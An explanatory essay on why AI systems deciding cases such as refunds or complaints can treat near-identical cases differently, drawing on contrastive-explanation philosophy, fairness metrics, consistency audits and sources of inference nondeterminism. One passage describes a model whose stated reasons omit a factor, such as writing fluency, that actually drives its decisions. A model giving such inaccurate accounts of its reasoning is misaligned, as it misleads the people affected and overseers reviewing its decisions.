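# Explaining why a deployed AI system treated two similar cases differently

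## What is being asked when two similar cases are treated differently?

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide individual cases, such as refund requests, loan applications and benefit claims. Sometimes a system approves one case and refuses another that looks almost the same, and the person refused, an auditor or a court asks why. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to account for the outputs of automated systems, deals mostly with the reasons for a single output. A question about two cases has a different structure, much of which philosophers of science worked out before anyone needed it for software.

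In an invented example, a retailer uses a language model to decide refund requests. Two customers bought the same headphones at the same price, used them for about three weeks and reported the same fault. The system approves request A and refuses request B. The case files, meaning the facts that the retailer holds about each case and would share with the customer, show that B's customer writes rougher English and, unlike A's, has had one refund before.

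B's customer could now ask three questions: why the system refused the request, what would have to change to get it approved, and why the system approved A's request but refused B's. People confuse these questions, and a correct answer to one can be useless for another. Suppose the system would have approved B if the customer had attached a photo of the fault. Attaching one is good advice for the next attempt, but the missing photo does not explain the difference from A, because A's customer attached no photo either. Three weeks of use may well have counted against B, and a full account of the refusal should mention it, but it does not explain the difference either, because A's headphones had been used for just as long.

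A two-case contrast is the question of why one case, B, got one outcome when another actual case, A, got a different one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, say that people often conflate contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which look for a minimal change of input that would alter the outcome. They concede that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. That seems right for B alone, where "why refusal rather than approval?" and "what would have brought approval?" are nearly the same question. The two questions differ again once A is included, because A is a real case with its own history.

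There is some evidence that comparison helps people. In an experiment in which 628 participants recommended exercises, Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations comparing the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved participants' own skill more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. This result bears only loosely on A and B, because the explanations compared the AI's choice with an expected answer, not with another person's case.

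### What would count as an answer

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton considers why Smith, but not Jones, contracted paresis, a brain disease that late-stage syphilis can cause. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference if Jones had no syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he rather than Jones fell ill. Lipton generalizes this into his difference condition: to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of what happened that has no corresponding event in the history of the other not happening.

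For the refund requests, we need to explain why the system refused B rather than A. The explanation must therefore be a cause of B's refusal that has no counterpart in A's history. Three weeks of use doesn't qualify, because A has a counterpart. The earlier refund and the rough English each qualify if they in fact helped cause the refusal. Being a difference isn't enough, since A and B also differ in order number, hour of arrival and customer's name, and a difference that had no effect on the decision can't explain it.

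Lipton introduced the requirement of a missing counterpart in response to a weaker proposal by David Lewis, which only requires citing a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. That is too easy to satisfy when there are two separate cases. The wear on B's headphones could not have caused a refusal of A, because it is wear on B's headphones. Under Lewis's proposal, it would therefore explain the contrast, even though A's headphones were just as worn.

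An answer can meet the condition without making the refusal likely. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, notes that only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis. On his analysis, the syphilis explains why one man rather than the other has paresis, but not why that man has paresis rather than not having it. Similarly, if the system approves most customers who have had an earlier refund, the earlier refund may explain why the system refused B rather than A, but it would not explain why the system refused B at all.

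Sober also argues that Lipton's condition is not always necessary. Suppose Willy and Sue belong to one gang and toss a coin to decide which of them robs the bank. That single toss explains both why Willy robbed the bank and why Sue didn't. A refund system could work the same way if, for instance, the retailer gave the model both requests together and told it that the budget allowed only one refund. The refund example assumes that the system decided A and B separately, so Lipton's pattern fits it.

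Lipton suspected that the comparison case is often a substitute. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill usually wants to know what would have been different had Smith stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so Jones is the closest available comparison. B's customer may likewise care little about A. But A should stay in the question, because a complaint about unequal treatment concerns both cases. Even if the retailer showed that refusing B was correct, the customer could still complain, and the retailer would have to defend approving A. Unlike a doctor studying Smith, an investigator can sometimes give an AI system the same case again with one thing changed.

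The computer scientist Tim Miller formalized Lipton's idea using structural models of causation in *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach* (2018). A structural model is a set of variables with equations that define how they depend on one another. To test whether a variable is a cause, one changes its value and recomputes the rest. An explanation in Miller's account pairs two different sets of values for the same variables, one that helped cause the first outcome and one that helped cause the second. When the contrast is with a hypothetical alternative, such as B being approved, the second set comes from an imagined change to B's own situation. The question about A and B is what Miller calls bi-factual, meaning that both events happened and both sets of values come from real situations.

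A small model shows why this matters. Let R = 1 if the customer has had an earlier refund, let L = 1 if the message is in rough English, and suppose that the system refuses only when both hold:

refusal = R × L

B has R = 1 and L = 1, and A has 0 for both. Either no earlier refund or better English would have been enough to get B approved, so each is a complete answer to what would have changed B's outcome. Explaining why the system refused B and approved A requires reporting both differences, (R = 1, L = 1) against (R = 0, L = 0). Citing the earlier refund alone would be true but misleading, because A's customer wrote fluently and would still have got the money with an earlier refund. Lipton left open how to treat several differences at once, some of which may have opposing effects. Methods for dividing a difference in output among inputs came later.

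*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines the two-case question in pure logic. One such question is why two people with similar backgrounds have different credit-risk ratings. The answer consists of a statement true of one person, a statement true of the other, and a shared context true of both. Each person's statement, together with the context, must logically entail that person's outcome. The answer must be as short as possible, and among equally short answers, the one with the largest shared context is best. If we ask why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the context, if anywhere, because it is true of both.

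The definition returns an error when no such set of statements exists, which happens whenever the listed facts do not determine the two outcomes. This error may be the definition's most useful feature here. An investigator whose files lack the deciding variable faces the same problem, and reading the files more closely will not help.

Two separate explanations, placed side by side, do not explain why the cases were treated differently. Suppose the retailer tells A's customer that the request came within the return period and described the fault clearly, and tells B's customer that the headphones show three weeks' use and that there has been an earlier refund. Every statement may be true, but B's request also came within the return period, and A's headphones show the same use. That leaves the clear description and the earlier refund, and neither letter shows whether A would have failed with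 B's history or B would have succeeded with A's wording. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) likewise argues that, in software that explains predictions, showing separate explanations of two instances together does not give a contrastive explanation, which has to take one instance as the reference and compare the other against it.

### What counts as similar

The complaint is that A and B are similar but were treated differently. Any two requests are alike in some ways and different in others, so judging the complaint requires a measure of which ways matter, and how much. The rule that equal cases should be treated equally doesn't apply here, because B had an earlier refund and so isn't exactly equal to A.

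Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the best-known measure. Their idea, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency, is that a system should treat two people about as differently as they differ for the task at hand, and no more. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people x and y, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. Let M(x) be the probabilities that the system gives to each possible outcome for x. The individual-fairness condition is then

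D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. With approval and refusal as the only outcomes, the simplest choice of D is just the gap between the two chances of approval. Suppose that the system would approve A in 90 runs out of 100 and B in 60. The gap is 0.30. If the people who set the distance have decided that rough English counts for nothing and one earlier refund counts for 0.10, the system violates the condition.

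The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Refusal rates of 1% and 4% differ by only 0.03, but one customer is four times as likely to be turned away. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a measure based on the ratio of the two probabilities, under which this difference is large. On either measure, the condition only limits how large the gap can be. A system that gave every customer the same chance of approval, whatever the request, would satisfy it, so they also aim to keep the expected loss from bad decisions as low as possible within that limit.

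Somebody has to choose the distance d, because the mathematics does not determine it. Dwork and colleagues expected that an outside body would typically do this. A regulator might impose the distance, or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and they admitted that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their framework. *The Fairness Field Guide* likewise leaves the definition to the people who set the policy and warns that this is not simple. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) accepts the aim of imposing the distance from outside and mentions a human arbiter as an alternative.

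Another difficulty is that in many realistic settings the right distance will not be a simple function of the features the system receives (*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, 2018). Whether two customers are alike for the purpose of a refund might depend on whether both are telling the truth about the fault, which no field in the order database records. The nearest thing to a public distance for refunds is probably the retailer's written policy. It may list earlier refunds as relevant and leave out how people write, but it is unlikely to specify how much weight one earlier refund should have.

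Even with a perfect choice of d, two similar customers can get different decisions, because the condition limits only the probability of each decision. Suppose two requests have no relevant difference and each has a 60% chance of approval, so the condition holds exactly. If the system decides them independently, the chance that it approves the first and refuses the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The chance that the two get different decisions is twice that, 0.48, so in nearly half of such pairs the refused customer would have a complaint that sounds reasonable.

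### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model computes these probabilities as it produces text. The model receives a prompt, a single text containing the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and anything else the surrounding software adds, such as passages retrieved from the refund policy. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens to compute a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. It uses the last of these to compute a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program then usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

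A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours high scores. If a token has score s and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose the model is about to produce its decision, "approve" has score 2.0, "refuse" has score 1.6, and every other token has a negligible chance. The probability of approval is about 60% at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5, and 98% at T = 0.1. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one, although conditions on the server can still shift the scores slightly.

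Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The program draws the tokens of this reasoning in the same way, and the model computes each one from the text so far, so one word early in the reasoning can change the decision several paragraphs later. The system's chance of approving B is then an average over all the chains of thought that the model might have written about B. A single response isn't enough to work out that chance, so the practical way to estimate it is to run the request many times and count the approvals.

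The decision-relevant state is everything that could have changed the output when the system made the decision: the assembled prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version, settings such as temperature, and server conditions. It includes far more than the case file that a customer or complaints officer sees.

### How the deciding variable can be missing

To meet Lipton's condition, an investigator has to find a cause in B's history that is absent from A's. The search can fail in four ways, and each would have to be prevented in a different way.

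The factor that decided the outcome may not appear in the case file. Perhaps the software retrieved an outdated version of the refund policy for B and the current version for A. The retailer's complaints officer compares the files, notices rough English and an earlier refund, and gives the customer one of these as the reason. Everyone accepts the explanation, but it is false. Only a record of the decision-relevant state, including which policy version the software retrieved, would have exposed the mistake.

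The variable may also be in the file but missing from the stated reasons. For example, the system's explanation for B might mention only three weeks of use, but the approval rate rises when someone rewrites the message in fluent English, keeps every fact the same, and runs the request many times. Fluency is then an unverbalized factor, meaning one that measurably changes decisions but does not appear in the model's stated reasons. Reviewers can find such a factor by experimenting on the input, but not by reading the stated reasons, however carefully.

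The variable may also be present in the activations but have no readable name. Any effect of the input on the output has to pass through the activations, so whatever in B's prompt led to the refusal must have left some trace there. But the trace is a pattern in a huge array of numbers, and it may not match "rough English", "earlier refund" or any other idea that people use. An investigator might find the pattern that separates B from A, and even reverse the refusal by altering it, without being able to tell the customer what the pattern represents.

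Finally, there may be no stable reason for the difference. A close call is a case that the system approves on some runs and refuses on others. Sober holds that a hypothesis explains why one thing is true rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. A coin's fairness, for example, does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Similarly, if A and B each had a 60% chance of approval, the probability that A would be approved and B refused was 0.24, the same as the probability of the reverse, so nothing in the two requests favours one result over the other. If the program logged its random numbers, an engineer could report that B's draw fell on the refusal side of the threshold and A's on the approval side. This would meet Lipton's condition, because it identifies a cause of B's refusal that A's history lacks, but it is hard to see how the customer could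 use it.

Chance can also account for only part of a difference. The system described earlier approves A in 90 runs out of 100 and B in 60. The probability that it approves A and refuses B is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Whatever lowers B's chances therefore explains why the system refused B rather than A. It doesn't explain why the system refused B rather than approving it, because approval was still the more likely outcome for B. The retailer can't tell from a single refusal whether B's chance of approval was 60% or zero, and someone would have to run B again to find out.

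## How often do AI systems decide near-identical cases differently?

The calculation that gave 48% for two requests with a 60% chance of approval each also applies when someone runs a single request twice. If the system approves the request with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

A flip is a change of decision when someone reruns a case or alters it in a way that should not matter. If a system chooses between two decisions and picks one of them with probability p on each independent run, two runs of the same case will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p = 0.5, 18% when p = 0.9 and about 4% when p = 0.98.

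A low average flip rate can hide a few cases that are close to coin tosses. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 requests twice and 20 of them, or 2%, get different decisions. This could happen because every request has a 99% chance of one outcome, or because 960 requests get the same decision every time and the other 40 are coin tosses, about half of which come out differently on any two runs. In the second situation, the honest explanation for those 40 customers' decisions would be chance.

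To tell these situations apart, the retailer has to run each request many times, and even then it can miss a close call:

| Chance of approval | Two runs disagree | Five runs all agree | Twenty runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 90% | 67% |

If a system refuses a request one time in ten, five runs will more often than not include no refusals, so its behavior will look stable. The table also shows why published figures are hard to compare. Some researchers report how often two runs disagree, while others report how many cases changed outcome at least once, a count that can only stay the same or rise as they add runs.

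### Running the same text again

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three language models which party should win each of 500 legal disputes. They sent each model the same text 20 times at temperature zero, where the answer should in principle never change. Claude 3.5 still changed its answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which runs only at temperature 1, changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions they tried.

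These rates are probably far higher than they would be for refund decisions. The disputes came from US appeals court rulings in which the judges had split two to one, and the summaries were meant to present both sides' arguments with equal strength. A question counted as unstable if just one of 20 answers differed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave nearly unanimous answers to a disproportionate number of questions. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

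An investigator can learn more from which questions were unstable than from how many were. If instability in each model had been independent of the others, about 12 questions would have been unstable for all three. The actual number was 24, which is more than expected by chance but still a small share, so most of the instability was specific to one model or another. A complaints officer therefore can't reliably identify close calls by judging which cases look hard.

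A legal expert also read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. If the refund system behaves like this, B's customer could get a sensible refusal letter on one run and an equally sensible approval letter on the next.

Whether to refuse a harmful request is another yes-or-no decision. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, 32% of the requests got more than one label across the settings. With a different model as the labeller, that figure was 27.3%, and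 the four models ranged from 18% to 28%.

Much of this comes from how the experiment counts flips. It pools different temperatures, whereas a deployed system normally runs at one. With the temperature held at zero, 5–12% of requests flipped across the five seeds, and some of those flips were measurement errors, because the labelling model sometimes gave identical responses different labels. The experiment also has a middle category for partial help. Counting partial help as compliance cut the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal cut the rate to 11.4%. These two-way figures are the closer analogy for a refund, which is either approved or refused.

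The flips were also concentrated in particular kinds of request. For 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen suggests that decisions are less stable where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Requests were sorted into topics by keyword, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is plausible for refunds as well. A policy that doesn't say how to treat an earlier refund would leave this kind of case to the model.

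Larger models seem to answer more consistently. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its answers matched. Small models were typically consistent on 50–80% of questions at low temperature. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were consistent on 87–99% of questions in a general-knowledge test.

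Overall accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. At temperature 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered only half of the general-knowledge questions consistently, yet its accuracy stayed close to 61.6% on every repetition, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A retailer that monitors its weekly approval rate could likewise see almost no change while individual customers' outcomes varied from run to run.

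*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) reports more recent figures from an audit of complaint handling. When Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text, scored the same complaint twice, its most probable option changed 2.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model run at temperature zero, matched its own decisions from two days earlier on 97.2% of identical texts. These rates of change are much lower than those for the legal disputes, but they don't show that models have become more consistent, because ordinary complaints are easier than cases that divided a court. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures don't show how consistent those are.

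### The same facts in different words

Running B again would show how much the decision depends on chance, but not whether the rough English mattered. Priest's audit was designed for that kind of question. It started from complaints that consumers had sent to a US financial regulator. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles imitated writers with every combination of age (younger or older), location (urban, suburban or rural), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high).

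Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each decided the complaints it had rewritten, and Jev scored both sets. Priest committed to the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier exploratory work.

Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off writers got slightly more generous remedies. On the 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap in any system was in GPT-4o-mini, where the rate of monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points higher for the college-educated style than for its counterpart (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83).

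Individual decisions varied much more. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% for Jev. With GPT-4o-mini, 14.6% of complaints got money in some styles but not in others. Priest ran this part of the analysis after seeing the main results, so it did not test a hypothesis fixed in advance.

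A gap between groups is a different quantity from the instability of one person's decision. A matched pair is two versions of one case that differ in a single chosen respect, here the writer's apparent education. If GPT-4o-mini decides the two versions differently in 3.8% of such pairs, its overall rate, then 38 of 1,000 complaints get money in only one version. For the college version to get money 0.47 percentage points more often, about 21 complaints must get money only in the college style and about 17 only in the high-school style. The group gap is the difference between those two counts, and the individual instability is their sum.

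The customer who wrote B could object that the system discriminates against people who write like them, or that the refusal depended on incidental wording. The difference is the evidence for the first objection and the sum is the evidence for the second. The sum could be large even if the difference were zero. Finding a group gap doesn't show that it caused this refusal, since 17 of the 38 complaints went the other way. B's wording could also have affected the decision even if there were no group gap.

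Decisions to grant money were less consistent than the 3.8% disagreement rate suggests. GPT-4o-mini granted money to only 8.6% of versions, so when two versions got the same decision, it was usually no money. If it granted money to one version, the chance that another version of the same complaint got none was about 22% (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). For GPT-5-mini, which granted money to 11.4% of versions, the same calculation gives about 28%. If GPT-4o-mini granted one version no money, the chance that another version got some was only about 2%. A retailer that approves nearly all requests would have the opposite pattern, and refusals like customer B's would be the less consistent decisions.

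Priest also included controls to find out what was changing the decisions, and measured the distance between two of Jev's sets of probabilities from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Scoring the same text twice gave an average distance of 0.021, and reversing the order of the options gave 0.058. Two rewrites from different rewriting models in the same style were 0.091 apart, and two in different styles were 0.092 apart. Changing the imitated writer therefore added almost nothing to the effect of rewording.

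Across versions of the same complaint, about 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy came from which model had done the rewriting, and 12% came from option order and noise. The imitated writer accounted for 1.6%, counting only effects that appeared with both rewriting models. Most of the remaining 39% probably came from the wording of particular rewrites, although it could include effects of writing style that appeared with only one of the two models.

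Small style gaps would mean little if the systems were ignoring the text. To check that they weren't, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints in two ways, either adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or making the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary remedies differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two. On the three-step scale of remedies, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times each system's largest style gap. But the style gaps are averages, so wording could still have mattered for a complaint that was already a close call.

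One possible remedy is to rewrite every message in the same plain, polite style before deciding the case. On 500 complaints, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's education and socioeconomic gaps by 94% and 87%, and the system remained about as sensitive to the facts. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reduction. Jev's results were worse, with its age and education gaps reversing direction. The rewriting did not detectably make either system's individual decisions more consistent. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement between versions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance. Priest suggests that rewriting doesn't steady decisions because a standardised message is just another paraphrase. A retailer that rewrote every message could remove the average disadvantage of writing like B and still leave B's refund dependent on how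 B's message happened to be rewritten.

The rewrites did not always keep the facts. Priest asked two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, to compare the rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they agreed poorly about which ones. Dropping every flagged rewrite, and any with altered dollar amounts, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only from 5.0% to 4.7%. So altered facts explain little of the instability, unless Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 both missed many of them.

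There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to B. The styles are a language model's imitation of how groups write, and the audit did not test English as a second language. The audit also had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so when two versions got different remedies, it could not show which decision was wrong.

### When a relevant fact changes

A and B also differ in a fact that may be relevant, the earlier refund, so a different decision isn't necessarily a flip. The system should respond to relevant facts and ignore the rest, and it can fail at either. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests both with 3,405 pairs of synthetic insurance claim files. In each pair, the second file changes selected facts so that one specific judgment, such as whether the customer disclosed something truthfully, should reverse. Fixed expert rules determine which other judgments should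 change and which should stay the same.

Six models judged each specific rule, and separately made three broader judgments: whether the contract and claimant were eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covered it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the range across all six models, were as follows:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| Specific judgment changed when it should | 84.8% | 69.7–84.8% |
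| Specific judgment held when it should | 96.4% | 92.9–97.4% |
| Broader judgment changed when it should | 67.8% | 51.8–69.1% |
| Broader judgment held when it should | 89.7% | 83.8–93.8% |

The more common failure was treating different cases alike. When the changed facts should have reversed a broader judgment, even the best model left it unchanged about 31% of the time. This failure doesn't prompt the kind of complaint B's customer might make, because both claimants get the same answer and have no reason to compare. If the retailer's policy counts earlier refunds against a customer, the system might well overlook B's earlier refund, in which case that refund could not explain the refusal.

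The models also changed 6–16% of the broader judgments that should have stayed the same. The benchmark compares two different files, not re-runs of one file, so this range isn't a flip rate for the models of 2026. Some of the changes may be chance, and others may be a consistent response to a fact that should not have mattered. Separating them would require repeat scoring, as Priest used. The clean synthetic files are probably also easier to judge than real claims, which can contain missing or conflicting evidence.

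### How consistent are people?

None of these rates shows whether the AI system is less consistent than the employee it replaced. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible baseline. The researchers studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, where judges choose whether to release defendants without requiring money in advance. For each of 21 judges, they compared the outcomes of similar cases that the judge had decided. For most judges, the outcomes matched 60–80% of the time. When a different judge had decided the similar case, the outcomes matched only about 50–60% of the time.

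The judges' 60–80% and GPT-4o-mini's 97.2% don't show that the model is more consistent, because they measure different things. GPT-4o-mini received identical text, whereas the judges decided different cases that were close to each other on recorded features such as offence type and age. The records leave a lot out. In one pair of family assaults with similar recorded features, the judge released only one defendant because the other's attack was more severe. This counts as inconsistency in the data, although it may have been careful judging.

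Other choices in the analysis raise the figure. Before comparing cases, Manchanda and colleagues removed about 18% of them because no simple model of the judge's behaviour could predict the outcome. They had read 100 of these and attributed them all to form errors or missing information, which is a fair reason to leave them out when modelling a judge. But removing decisions that don't fit a judge's pattern also makes the judge look more consistent.

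The level of agreement expected by chance is also uncertain. Manchanda and colleagues compare their results with 50%, which assumes that both outcomes are equally likely. But judges refused release without payment in 82.5% of all the cases. Two unrelated decisions made at that rate would match 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), which is in the middle of the range reported for most judges. Different judges matched less often than that, so the sampled cases may have had a different mix of outcomes, and 71% may not be the right baseline either.

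For a fair comparison, the refund system could be tested the way the judges were, by pairing each past request with the most similar one in the case files and counting how often the decisions match. The system would probably score lower than it does on re-runs, because the paired requests would differ in ways the files don't record. Testing judges by giving them the same case twice is difficult because they may remember it.

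The expert checks in *InsClaimBench* are a closer match in one respect, because the experts worked from identical files. Two pairs of claims experts took part, and the members of each pair judged the same claims independently. They agreed on 91.5% of the judgments in one pair and 91.3% in the other. These figures measure agreement between two people, so the AI equivalent would be two different models deciding B's request rather than one model deciding it twice.

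## What can differ when the two case files look the same?

In Priest's audit, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision on nearly 3% of complaints when it received exactly the same text two days later. Something other than the text that affects the decision must have changed. The retailer could likewise compare the case files of A and B line by line and still miss the cause of the refusal.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the places where such a difference can enter into layers. One of their examples is a customer-support agent that handles refunds. An agent is a system in which the model can call tools, such as an order lookup, and use the results before it decides. Their typology puts numerical computation, routing and model version in a single layer, but an investigator would look for a rounding difference and a misrouted request in different places, so numerical computation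 has its own row here:

| Layer | How it could separate A from B | What the case file would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The two requests had equal chances but different random draws | Nothing |
| Numerical computation | B's request shared a server with more requests from other people | Nothing |
| Model version and routing | B's request went to a misconfigured server | At most the model's name |
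| Assembled context | The software showed the model different past cases for B | Usually nothing |
| Parsing and fallbacks | The model's answer on B failed a format check, and the software refused by default | The refusal, but not the model's answer |
| Tools and live data | The order database was slow to respond for B | The data as it stands today |

### Sampling

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. If the model gives "approve" a 60% chance, the program takes the next number between 0 and 1 and approves if it is below 0.6. A's request might get 0.41 and B's 0.73, and nothing about either customer affects which number comes next.

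In an agent, random sampling can determine which action the system takes, as well as which words it writes. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a model chooses its first action on a refund request. It assigns a probability of 63.7% to looking up the order, 20.2% to escalating the case, 14.2% to asking for clarification and 1.9% to denying the request. At temperature zero, the agent would always look up the order first. With sampling, it would deny about one request in 50 without looking anything up.

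How often this happens depends on settings that the case file doesn't record either. At temperature 2 instead of 1, the chance of an immediate denial would be 7.9%. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest before the draw. A 95% threshold would rule out the immediate denial, because the probabilities of the other three actions already add up to 98.1%, but a 99% threshold would not.

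### How server load changes the arithmetic

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores themselves can still change from run to run. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. If a computer kept only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

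(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small beside 1e20 that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. Smaller discrepancies are common. In the same post, adding one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A language model's scores come from a huge number of additions, often in formats with little precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1.00012 rounds to exactly 1. Rounding alone doesn't explain why the computer would add the numbers in a different order for B than for A.

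Servers process several requests at once, in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly change a score. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the result. The batch size depends on how many requests are arriving at that moment. If A's request arrived at a quiet time and B's at a busy one, the server may have done B's arithmetic in a different order because of unrelated requests from other customers.

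Thinking Machines disputes the popular explanation that outputs differ because the order of addition depends on which processor core finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times in a row on a graphics processor (GPU), gave results that were identical to the last bit, and the computation that a model normally uses to produce text has no step that depends on which core finishes first. According to this account, a server that received exactly the same batch would produce the same output. Other researchers still mention the scheduling of parallel operations as a cause, but the experiments described below don't test the two accounts against each other.

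To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the engineers forced the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that batching caused the differences. If the prompt had asked for a refund decision, many differently worded answers might still have reached the same decision.

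Tiny errors matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same text up to that point, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The temperature was zero, so the model picked the most likely token each time, and the two answers diverged from there.

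Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Models that write a long chain of thought were the least stable. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only about 1 point on a second mathematics test. The two models that answered without long reasoning stayed below 2 points on both tests. A long chain of thought contains more places where two tokens can nearly tie, so a refund system that reasons at length before deciding could be more exposed to rounding than one that answers at once.

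Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far the probabilities themselves move. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside randomly chosen other prompts. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the gap between the highest and lowest value was under 0.01%, and for roughly 1% it reached 5%. The large movements were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9.)

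The formula that converts scores into probabilities explains this pattern. Suppose that only "approve" and "refuse" have a real chance, with scores s₁ and s₂, at temperature 1. The probability of "approve" is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

and a small change δ in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding changes the gap by 0.1, a probability of 60% moves by about 2.4 percentage points and one of 98% by only 0.2. The factor p(1 − p) also determines how often two random draws on the same request disagree. So the requests that are most exposed to chance in sampling are also the most exposed to rounding.

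Fu and colleagues tested small open models, each on a single processor. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and types of hardware. They expect that spreading a model over several processors could add more.

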